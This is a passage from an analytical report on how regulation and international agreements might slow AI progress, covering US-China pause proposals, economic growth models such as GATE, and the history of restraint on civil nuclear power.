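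Each country in the game is a single decision-maker. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A might enrich the average Chinese citizen while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to approve it. Another replied that those leaders would be in more danger if they lost the race. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, includes critics who think that China would never accept second place and the United States would never accept equality, which would rule out any terms acceptable to both.

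Kokotajlo now regrets that in the scenario almost nothing important happens before the agreement with China. He told Lawfare that domestic regulation may be easier to pass and would make an agreement more likely. A modeller who accepts this can't treat domestic regulation and an agreement as independent events, since most futures with an agreement would also have earlier domestic rules.

A third country complicates enforcement. In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson imagines that Europe is also at the frontier, with some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not stop a European breakout alone and would have to rely on China, which might be helping Europe.

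### Whether algorithms would escape the agreement

Ideas are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count. One commenter on the announcement expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project argues that compulsory publication reduces this risk, even though it seems to increase it, because companies have less reason to pay for research that competitors can copy for free. It also says that Plan A includes other substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress.

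Publication may do little to slow development, since being first still has advantages and researchers like to publish. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

A sceptic of regulation doubted that governments could use it to slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the sceptic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a technique that makes its AI seem slightly smarter. By the time American and Indian regulators have discussed it, European and American companies are using something similar, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement.

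A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied to the fear of a sudden leap that few large improvements have worked with far less compute than leading models use. That is some reassurance about a single breakthrough, but less about many small ones, since Barnett's count suggests that about half of recent innovations would have been possible on eight chips.

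### Restricting compute instead

Davidson worries most about the compute that accumulates while algorithms are held back. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would originally have taken a year could take less than a day.

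Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster, a lower figure that is close to Gan's assumption. With that figure, the explosion would take about four days, and either figure would leave governments little time to react.

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States and China both hold kill switches for the new data centres, or each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement breaks down, they destroy the new chips and return to roughly the compute they had before the agreement.

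Davidson doubts that governments would go through with the plan. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking, but this plan requires a government to attack when it discovers cheating, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

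He leans towards freezing chip production first and letting algorithms improve slowly. This has drawbacks, because hidden projects can steal software and because large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small ones that don't. But governments can add data centres later if the approach fails, while they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. In Gan's model, a complete freeze on compute would also stop the response window from shrinking.

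One commenter wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, so that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous in a world where nobody else had many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit both the scale of training and dangerous research.

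### Critics who reject a pause

Other critics oppose every version of the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about making the models of 2026 safe. Tabarrok also argues that safety has improved alongside capability because customers want it. Larsen replied that Plan A pauses only once AI has reached the level of top experts. His reply addresses the objection about pausing too early, but not the claim that companies will solve the safety problem without a pause.

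Ramez Naam objects that control over chips and research is authoritarian, even if well-intentioned. He says he would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan A is too permissive. He expects humans and AIs working together on safety would probably reach wrong answers, and hopes the attempt would persuade leaders to shut down development.

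Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the dispute is mostly about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. A modeller could then tie the start of restraint to events in the forecast instead of choosing a year. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines for AI with almost no hesitation.

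## Economic growth models: regulation as slower adoption

In an economic takeoff model, revenue from the work AI does funds its further development, so rules that keep AI out of hospitals, courts and schools change the dates the model predicts. Whether unemployment rises above 25%, one of the warning signs Buterin suggested, also depends on both what AI can do and where the law lets people use it.

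### The feedback loop in GATE

In an economic takeoff model, companies spend on chips and research, and AI can then do more tasks. Output rises because factories can produce chips much faster than a country can raise and train workers. Some of the extra output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks. Growth accelerates until the economy runs short of something that investment can't quickly provide, such as land or work that still needs a human.

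*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, models this loop for the whole world economy. Its first part tracks effective compute:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + new chips as a share of the existing stock − 30%.

The 30% is annual depreciation. Algorithmic efficiency, *S*, grows at a rate proportional to

*R*^0.14 / *S*^0.32,

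where *R* is annual spending on software research. Progress slows further as *S* approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times its 2025 level by default.

The second part converts compute into automation. At the start, AI can do 10% of tasks. That share begins to rise when effective training compute passes about 4 × 10³⁰ operations, and it reaches 100% at 3 × 10³⁶. Each order of magnitude in between automates another 15% of tasks. Running a model for longer on a hard task can replace up to two and a half orders of magnitude of training compute.

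The third part turns work into output, *Y*, which is proportional to

*N*^0.65 × *K*^0.35.

Here *K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and *N* combines the work that people and AI do on every task. Calculating *N* means raising the work on each task to the power ρ, averaging over all tasks, and raising the result to the power 1/ρ. In GATE, ρ is always negative (−0.65 by default), so extra work on some tasks can't fully make up for a shortage on others. The further ρ is below zero, the more a shortage lowers *N*.

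In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the split that gives the greatest welfare over time, and welfare depends only on consumption. AI can't cause a catastrophe in the model, so the planner never has a reason to hold it back, and the modeller has to impose any restraint.

### Frictions, and what the model omits

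In the default results of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. *Explosive growth*, meaning more than 30% a year, requires AI to automate 50–70% of tasks. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

These results already include some friction, because expanding chip production quickly is expensive. Buying chips equal to half the world's existing stock in one year costs almost four times the normal price, and buying chips equal to the whole stock costs ten times as much as normal.

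Users can switch on three more frictions. Developers may capture only part of the value of their research, investors may be unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers may be unable to change jobs when AI takes over their tasks. With all three switched on, the economy grows 12% a year at 40% automation, and growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

None of these frictions is a law, though the *GATE* paper lists rules against automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, as something later versions might include. The model also leaves out competition between companies, shortages of training data, and technical progress outside AI. Epoch AI, which built GATE, does think regulation could matter, since its *AI in 2030* counts tight regulation among the most credible reasons for AI to depart from its current trends. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional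 forecasts, separate from its own predictions, and this report classes them as full-speed forecasts.

### Putting a law into GATE

The *GATE* paper suggests that users imitate regulation by capping training runs or taxing chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think governments could enforce limits on runs above roughly 10²⁷ operations for some time, because such runs need so much hardware. If runs were capped at that level in GATE, better algorithms could eventually make a capped run equivalent to 10³¹ operations under the model's default ceiling on algorithmic progress, and longer running times could raise this to 3 × 10³³. AI could then do about 55% of tasks, but algorithmic progress slows so much near its ceiling that automation would stay well below 55% for decades. A permanent cap in GATE therefore limits how far automation goes, and its effect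 can't be expressed as a single number of years of delay.

The effect of a chip tax depends on the cost of rapid expansion. If the planner buys as many chips each year as the world already has, a tax that doubles the price of chips cuts annual purchases to 69% of the existing stock, provided an extra chip is worth as much as before. After depreciation, the stock grows by 39% a year instead of 70%.

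Laws aimed at research have much less effect in GATE. Halving spending on software research slows algorithmic progress by only 9%, because the exponent on spending is 0.14. That is a third of the effect of halving research compute in Tadepalli's formula. A modeller who used GATE to study limits on research would get short delays largely because of this exponent, which GATE's developers based loosely on the development of a chess program.

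The setting for investor uncertainty can represent fear of a law that doesn't exist yet. Potlogea and Ho give the planner a 50% belief that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The equations would be identical if investors feared that legislators would stop automation at 30%. Together with the friction on research, this belief cuts AI investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research friction alone barely changes first-year investment. Fear of regulation could therefore slow AI years before a legislature votes, or without any vote at all.

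Actual investment is far lower still. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, while OpenAI's Stargate project was worth $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho list expected regulation and punitive taxes, the cost of robots, and conformism as possible reasons, but can't tell which matters most. The model may also be wrong. Modellers therefore can't use this gap to measure how much regulation investors expect.

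### When 30% of the economy cannot automate

A rule that keeps humans in charge of hospitals and courtrooms limits the share of tasks AI does, however capable it becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the effect on output. Suppose that humans keep a share *s* of tasks, that AI supplies unlimited work on the rest, and that all displaced workers move to the human tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

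*s*^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

If regulated sectors produce 30% of output and all tasks start at the same size, *s* is 0.3. With GATE's default ρ, output rises 21-fold.

Unlimited work is a poor assumption when sectors are easy to substitute, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge for values of ρ near zero. At a ρ of −0.2, the formula gives a 1,372-fold rise in output. The table is instead based on AI supplying 100 times as much work on the automated 70% as people did. Without regulation, output would then rise 100-fold, or 58% a year over a decade. The table's growth rates are also calculated over a decade, come on top of ordinary growth, and require ordinary capital to keep pace.

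| Substitution between sectors | Rise in output if workers can move | Growth per year | Rise in output if workers can't move | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (ρ = −0.2) | 28-fold | 39% | 15-fold | 31% |
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65) | 15-fold | 31% | 5.4-fold | 18% |
| Hard (ρ = −2) | 6.1-fold | 20% | 1.8-fold | 6% |

When substitution is hard, cheap manufactured goods are little use to someone who needs a surgeon. As automated products get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on the regulated ones, so the economy's growth depends increasingly on the part that isn't improving. Economists call this a *Baumol effect*. If customers could replace the regulated service altogether, for example by using an app instead of a lawyer, ρ could be positive and the regulation would hardly limit growth, but GATE doesn't allow positive values of ρ.

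Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14 plausible, based on studies of how easily the American economy substitutes capital for labour. Those studies don't measure how easily people substitute food for medical care, so the bottom row may deserve more weight than this range suggests. Even in that row, growth is several times today's rate if displaced workers can retrain as nurses or court clerks. Rules that also restrict who may enter these professions would move the economy towards the right-hand columns.

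The surge is temporary. Once AI has supplied all the work it can on the other 70%, output can grow only as fast as the regulated sectors improve. If legislators then open those sectors to AI, output at the default ρ can rise almost sevenfold again. A modeller therefore needs to know how long the rule lasts, because a temporary ban delays much of the growth.

### Whether competition defeats regulation

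These calculations assume that the rules hold. In a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, Davidson tentatively put the chance of it happening this century at 30%, provided that developers build sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Ben Jones and Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, said regulation could curtail AI's effect on growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10–33%. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They accept that copyright law could cut off training data and that a visible disaster could frighten governments into acting, but they expect competition to undermine the rules. Advanced AI could bring a decisive military advantage and raise output many times over, so each government has a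 strong reason to let its own developers proceed. As chips and algorithms improve, enforcement also requires increasing surveillance. They think AI regulation will be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others. It is much weaker evidence about whether a country will restrict its own use, since England was using the machines at home as fast as it could.

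Competition between states is also weaker in some sectors than in others. A government that falls behind in military AI may lose a war, and a carmaker that can't automate loses customers to foreign rivals, but a country that requires human judges doesn't lose trials to other countries. Much of health care, education and law is local in the same way, and these sectors already have licensing rules that require a qualified person to do the work. Opponents of automation there only need to block changes to those rules, which is usually easier than passing a new law.

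Countries that kept such rules would give up much more than they do today, and voters would notice if neighbouring countries had cheap, excellent medicine. That may eventually weaken the rules, but a timeline model also has to account for how long this takes. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could keep growth near historical rates for several decades. A ten-year delay wouldn't count as blocking explosive growth this century, so a modeller can't use their 10–33% estimate as the probability that regulation delays an economic milestone due in 2035.

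They also point out that the obstacles are related. If AI turns out to be less valuable than growth models predict, governments give up less by regulating it. Strict regulation is then most likely in the futures where it reduces growth the least, so multiplying its probability by its average effect would overstate the expected loss of growth.

The economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, published in Asterisk magazine, and presented their disagreement as part of a wider split between economists and people who work on AI. In a note on the debate, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy describes himself as the sceptic but grants that some fairly mainstream growth models imply Besiroglu's conclusion. A sceptic who accepts the equations has to reject one of the assumptions behind them, and one of the easiest to doubt is that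 AI will be allowed to do any task it can do.

### Alexander's gap between capability and use

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) estimates the *diffusion gap*, which he defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He attributes much of the probability above three years, and almost all of the probability above ten, to regulation. This implies nearly a 50% chance that regulation stretches the gap beyond a decade.

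Alexander's evidence is thin. He notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and he expects AI to prove itself first in jobs that need no government approval, then win approval elsewhere. His ten-year median comes mainly from personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable, and from signs that AI is spreading faster. But computers spread slowly for reasons other than regulation, and similar reasons could account for some of the gaps longer than ten years now. He answers that AI, unlike computers, can do the work of installing itself, so only the law would slow it down.

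Alexander expects AI to take a median of four years to go from being able to do most knowledge work to clearly surpassing the best human minds. In most of his scenarios, superhuman AI therefore exists before offices have finished adopting ordinary AI. A forecaster who added his ten-year adoption gap to the arrival date of superhuman AI would be misusing it, because the gap applies to the spread of ordinary AI.

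His dates also leave out the largest form of restraint, an international pause. He states this assumption in a footnote, but elsewhere in the essay he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop. He thinks a good pause could provide an extra 20 to 50 years. His timeline therefore factors in his expectations about domestic adoption rules but assumes there is no treaty.

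### How much restraint would be best

Other economic models include the dangers that GATE omits and calculate how much restraint a society should choose. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) presents the simplest. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Society should keep using AI until that ratio reaches ten, because beyond that point the 1% risk outweighs the benefit of 10% growth.

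How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly people's satisfaction levels off as they consume more, since richer people who gain little from more money have more to lose by dying. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% risk of extinction. On the scale economists use to measure how quickly satisfaction levels off, the logarithm is 1. At 2, where it levels off faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. GATE's default of 1.45 gives just under nine years.

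Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) adds learning about whether the technology is dangerous. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI would cause a disaster at a hazard rate of 20% a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 8%. Waiting is valuable because some sectors can't easily go back to the old technology after a disaster. The best policy therefore starts with limited use and expands it at an increasing pace. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

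More restraint doesn't always reduce risk in these models. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can lower the total risk by getting people through the dangerous period sooner.

An optimal delay is the one a planner who cared about everyone would choose, which makes it a poor forecast of the actual delay. Companies, legislators and rival governments will make the decisions, and their interests are narrower. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. If the best delay is nine years, politicians might impose none, or they might pass a ban in a panic and leave it in place for thirty. The optimum in GATE is far from real behaviour, since its planner would have spent fifty times Stargate's budget on AI in a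 single year.

A forecaster would need to add the probability that governments adopt something like the optimal policy, and estimate how late and how loosely they would do it. Models of optimal policy are more useful for setting the values that governments place on survival and growth in Gan's agreement game. Gan had to invent these values, but a model like Jones's could at least derive them from stated assumptions about what people want.

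## Civil nuclear power

Klee and Matthew Barnett both looked to nuclear power for evidence of how much restraint societies actually impose. Nuclear power fell far short of expectations, but it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall was deliberate, because opposition spread in the same decade that electricity demand slowed and interest rates soared.

### The shortfall

A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW). *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm) collects forecasts that the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made in 1974. The table compares them with a later IAEA forecast and the outcome. The world total for 2000 comes from the Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009).

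| Capacity in 2000, in GW | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| AEC forecast, 1974 | 850–1,400 | 2,450–3,950 |
| IAEA forecast, 1974, most likely | – | 3,600 |
| IAEA forecast, 1974, maximum | – | 5,300 |
| IAEA forecast, 1980 | – | 1,030–1,650 |
| Outcome | about 98 | 349 |

World capacity ended up 90% below the IAEA's most likely figure, and American capacity 88–93% below the AEC's range. Capacity has changed little since. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* gives 377 GW from 413 reactors at the end of 2025, plus 19.7 GW in reactors that have suspended operation.

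The 1974 forecasts make a poor baseline, however. The IAEA forecast 255 GW of world capacity for 1980, but the actual figure was 135 GW. Forecasts were also changing quickly. American forecasts for 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded that officials cut the low American forecast for 2000 from 850 to 625 GW in 1975. By 1980, six years before the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's cuts to its world forecast already accounted for 60–79% of the eventual gap.

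Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, bases two projections of nuclear capacity on what countries had actually built. The cautious one adds 30 GW a year from 1985, the rate at which reactors were then opening, and reaches roughly 700 GW in 2000. The bolder one continues the acceleration of 1960–76 and reaches 1,152 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 50% below the cautious projection and 70% below the bolder one. The cautious projection probably understates the loss, since restraint had begun well before 1985. The bolder one becomes implausible by 2015, when nuclear power would have replaced all the world's coal-fired electricity and three quarters of its gas-fired electricity, with little left to replace.

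### How restraint worked

No American law banned nuclear power. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) traces the opposition to local campaigns, such as the one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s. These campaigns grew into national organisations. They never defeated nuclear power in Congress, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, kept tightening its safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

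Rule changes during construction were especially damaging because builders had to redesign and redo finished work. Companies had made themselves vulnerable to such changes by starting to build many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, according to Koomey in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

Opponents also fought plants in court. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, reports that Shoreham in New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and Diablo Canyon in California 17 years and $5.6 billion. Delay adds interest costs even when the plant itself doesn't change. If a utility spends the same amount each year and pays 10% interest, stretching construction from five years to twelve raises the final cost by 46%, even with the same total spending on labour and materials. At 5% interest, the increase is 20%. Interest rates were higher in 1980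 than in 1965, so a lawsuit in 1980 did more harm than the same lawsuit would have done in 1965, and some of that harm came from the combination of opposition and high interest rates.

Some statistical evidence suggests that local politics affected nuclear construction costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that pro-environmental politics were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Many environmentalists at the time preferred coal, so one would expect this pattern if opposition raised costs. Expensive labour or generally strict building rules explain it less well, because they would have affected both kinds of plant.

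Whether safety rules count as deliberate restraint depends partly on the definition. Koomey points out that some of the tightening was justified, so the expense of it was part of the true cost of a safe reactor. Heninger can't tell whether activists intended regulation to stop construction or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. Congress chose to have a strict regulator but never voted to go three decades without a new reactor.

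### Three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the cost of those plants rose sharply. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident halted the fleet's growth.

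The American market for new reactors collapsed five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident can explain why half-built plants took longer to finish, but it doesn't explain the timing of the cancellations well.

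The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the explosion. Depending on the controls, the average country gained 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 democracies and at most 0.3 in the other countries.

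These figures probably overstate Chernobyl's effect on decisions to build. Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, and a reactor that opened in 1987 had usually been under construction for at least five years. Lang's data show that construction starts peaked in 1976 and openings in 1985, so openings would have fallen in the late 1980s even without the accident. Comparing the years before and after 1986 counts that fall as an effect of Chernobyl. The same problem affects the finding of a larger drop in democracies, because they had been building most of the reactors and the earlier slump in orders would have reduced their openings the most.

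Their evidence on politics is better. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches, though they spoke no more than others about other safety issues. Nuclear power's competitors seem to have turned public fear into policy. A modeller who expects an AI accident to trigger regulation should also consider who would profit from that regulation.

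After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and has since restarted only some. Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan adopted or confirmed plans to phase out nuclear power.

### Austria, Italy and Germany

The clearest evidence of restraint comes from governments that closed working reactors or refused to open finished ones, because the money to build them had already been spent. In 1978, Austrian voters narrowly rejected starting up a completed plant at Zwentendorf, and the country still has no nuclear power.

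Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, on three technical questions about nuclear power. The anti-nuclear side won each with 70–80% of the vote, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake and planned new reactors. In 2011, a few months after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected that plan.

Germany did not start building any new reactors after 1982. Around 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government relaxed that plan, then accelerated it after Fukushima, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half the fleet added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution. The estimated benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents,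 were $0.2 billion.

Restraint caused nearly all of the loss in these cases, but they account for little of the global shortfall. Germany's whole fleet had a capacity of about 20 GW before Fukushima, while global capacity was more than 3,000 GW below the IAEA's 1974 forecast. Most of the missing reactors were never finished, and the cause is much harder to identify for those.

### Why reactors became expensive

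The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 paper in which Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose steeply in the United States and much more slowly in most other countries, and fell steadily in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. If they are right, something about American institutions caused the steep rise there, and restraint is an obvious candidate.

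In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the data cover only *overnight costs*, which exclude interest during construction. This is a serious omission for measuring restraint, because much of the cost of delay is interest. They also argue that the French figures are too low. Adding missing engineering costs raises the total from €73 billion to €83 billion, and adding interest brings it to €106 billion. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor has checked them. They say that costs rose everywhere else from the 1970s onwards.

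*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compares the cost of the same standard American reactor design in 1976 and 1987, divided into 61 accounts. Indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase. A government cost database from 1988 lists new safety rules among the causes, but also rework, inflexible quality checks, inadequate preparation and low morale.

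The 72% is therefore not an estimate of what regulation cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues come closest to such an estimate in their analysis of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to research and redesign partly aimed at safety. Most of the rest came from declining performance on site that no rule directly required. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours and blamed missing tools and materials for about a quarter of that lost time.

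The 30% figure is a weak basis for generalising because the containment building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and 80% of the increase came after 1987, when the United States was building hardly any reactors.

### Demand, interest rates and gas

The US General Accounting Office's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) examined why utilities were cancelling and delaying power plants of every kind. It listed slower growth in demand first, followed by difficulty in raising money, slow regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems. Only slow regulation and the doubts about nuclear power could count as restraint. By 1983, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 nuclear units, nearly 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered.

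American electricity use grew about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and about 3% a year after the oil crises. The slowdown left utilities with far too many power stations. They normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by Koomey's figures, they had 27% more in 1974 and between 30% and 41% more in most years from then until 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20% in about 1980, which hurt nuclear plants more than other power plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

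Coal plants are a rough comparison because they faced the same fall in demand. From 1972 to 1983, utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units. The fall in demand can't explain that difference by itself. High interest rates could explain part of it, and restraint and poor management probably explain much of the rest.

Cheap gas came too late to cause the slump of the 1970s, but it helps explain why construction didn't resume. Heninger quotes 2020 estimates of $44–73 per megawatt-hour for American gas power and $129–198 for new nuclear power. He also calculates that nuclear power would cost about $60 if Americans could build as cheaply as South Koreans. At that price, gas might have had little or no advantage, so even this commercial cause depends partly on whatever made American construction so expensive.

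### France, South Korea and China

France decided on its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and protesters had much less success there than in the United States or Germany. France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. The IAEA forecast in 1974 that nuclear power would supply nearly 40% of the world's generating capacity by 2000. France shows that a determined government could reach a very high share with the technology of the time.

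France also shows that costs can rise without much opposition. In Lang's data, each doubling of world nuclear capacity after the early 1970s came with a 28% increase in overnight costs in France and a 94% increase in the United States. On a logarithmic scale, where repeated percentage increases add up, the French rise is 37% of the American one. The other 63% is a crude upper estimate of how much restraint contributed to the American rise, because it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two countries. For example, the GAO noted in 1989 that 64 utilities owned the 110 licensed American plants. If critics are right that French costs are understated, restraint probably contributed less.

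A single utility designs, builds and runs South Korea's reactors, and it started with large imported models. If the utility's own figures are accurate, its costs fell by 33% with each doubling of world capacity. Restraint came later there, when progress toward a goal of 60% nuclear electricity stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts.

China has built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* credits both China and South Korea with building mature designs in long series. Yet nuclear power supplies only a small share of China's electricity. A government that faces little opposition and builds cheaply can still prefer other sources of energy, so a modeller shouldn't assume that, without protests, every country would have relied on nuclear power as heavily as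 France.

### The attributable share

Goodman and Krymm recall that before the oil crisis, forecasters firmly expected electricity use to keep growing at 7–8% a year. Over the 26 years to 2000, 3% annual growth leaves demand at 37% of the level that 7% growth would have produced. As a rough estimate, if nuclear power had kept its expected share of that smaller market, the AEC's low forecast of 850 GW for the United States would have fallen to about 316 GW. Actual capacity was about 98 GW.

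Slow demand therefore explains 534 of the 752 missing gigawatts, or 71%, and causes specific to nuclear power explain the remaining 29%. A modeller who started with the nuclear causes would get a different split. Those causes reduced nuclear power to 31% of its expected market share, which would have removed 78% of the missing capacity even if demand had grown as forecast. Both calculations are correct because the effects of the two causes multiply, so the share assigned to each depends on which is calculated first.

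Restraint was only one of the nuclear causes. If it accounted for 30% (the containment estimate) to 63% (the comparison with France) of their effect, it caused 9% to 49% of the whole shortfall, or about 65 to 370 GW. This assumes that each cause contributed the same share to lost capacity as to higher costs, which no study has tested. The AEC may also have assumed growth slower than 7% after the oil crisis, in which case demand explains less of the shortfall and restraint could explain more.

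Lang suspects that fear of nuclear power and the political response to it were the root cause, though he doesn't test this. Costs in his data began to rise in the late 1960s, before electricity demand slowed and before any of the three accidents. This supports his view, but companies were also rushing to build much larger reactors at the time, with little experience of building them.

### Reversals up to 2026

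Several governments have since changed their minds. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island agreed in 2024 to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres. Writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, Guerra and Khlaaf reported that AI companies want 5 to 50 GW of additional nuclear power by 2028. Guerra and Khlaaf object to weakening safety rules to provide it.

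New reactors can't meet the upper end of that demand in time, since even Chinese builders need four to six years to finish one. Restarting closed reactors and running old ones longer can help sooner, but there are few closed reactors to restart. Lifting restraint on nuclear power therefore doesn't immediately restore the capacity that restraint prevented.

The IAEA's latest projections are for 641 to 1,045 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050. In a year, the agency has raised the low figure by 14% and the high one by 5%. Even the high figure is only about equal to the agency's lowest 1980 forecast for 2000.

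### The five measures

The ranges below are wide partly because the baselines differ. The low figure for depth is a world average that includes countries with little restraint, so the cut was probably deeper in the countries that did restrain nuclear power. For breadth, the low figure counts only the United States, which the AEC expected to have 35% of the world's nuclear capacity in 2000. The high figure counts every country outside the communist bloc, including France, and is certainly too high.

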